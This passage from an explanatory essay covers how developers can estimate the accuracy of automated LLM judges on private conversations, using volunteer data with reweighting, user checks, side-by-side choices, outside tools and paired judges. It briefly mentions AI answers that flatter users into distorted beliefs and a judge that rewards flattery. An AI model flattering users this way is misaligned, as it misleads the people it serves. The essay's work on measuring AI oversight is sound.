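The result is 10%. But the private conversations might be longer, and more of the answers might depend on something the user said much earlier. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers there, the developer would see the same 13.5% flagged when about 19% of answers are harmful.

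#### Reading some conversations with permission

The most direct remedy is to check the judge on real conversations. The people who checked Clio's summaries read 200 conversations under internal rules that let a few employees do so for limited purposes. A developer could instead ask users to volunteer their conversations, or pay users for them, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did in their study of health advice.

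Volunteers' conversations will differ from other people's, but the developer can correct for differences that software can measure. Suppose a judge rates 95% of volunteers' short conversations correctly and 80% of their long ones. If 10% of their conversations are long, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. If Clio or a similar system finds that 40% of private conversations are long, the developer should expect the judge to be 89% accurate on private conversations. This reweighting assumes that volunteers' long conversations are typical of everyone else's.

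#### Asking users to check the labels

Users could also check labels on their own conversations. An app could tell a user that software had flagged an answer for overlooking something in their medical history, ask if that is right, and send only the "yes" or "no" to the developer. This would suit facts that users know well, such as whether a question was about their own health or their mother's. It would work badly for flattery, since Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs. A user might also be upset to learn that software had labeled their conversation delusional.

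Side-by-side choices would be less intrusive. The judge and the user would each pick an answer, and software would report only how often they matched. But careless users would make a good judge look worse. If a user chose carefully 60% of the time and clicked at random otherwise, even a judge with identical preferences would match them only 80% of the time. Matches also show only that the judge can predict what the user likes, which a judge that rewarded flattery could do very well.

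#### Taking the judge to the data

OpenAI acknowledges in a post on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence about how advanced models behave often depends on data that only their developers have. The post examines whether outsiders could use WildChat instead of private conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave.

Outside researchers can also study conversations without seeing them. In a pilot of a tool called Anthropic Insights, they chose what to study while the conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers. They received only aggregated results, which Anthropic reviewed by hand. Letting outsiders choose the questions makes the public less dependent on the company's choices, but the researchers couldn't compare the software's labels with the conversations.

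Running two judges on the same private conversations would expose some mistakes, because when they disagree about a label, at least one must be wrong. But it would miss any mistakes they share. In the study of emotional support, Qwen and Claude agreed with each other more than either agreed with the experts. Some of that gap may come from noise in the experts' ratings, but some probably comes from errors the two models share.

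A developer could look for shared errors by mixing the private conversations with others from volunteers or contractors that have known answers. The test would be informative only if both sets were equally hard to judge, which nobody could confirm without reading some of the private conversations.
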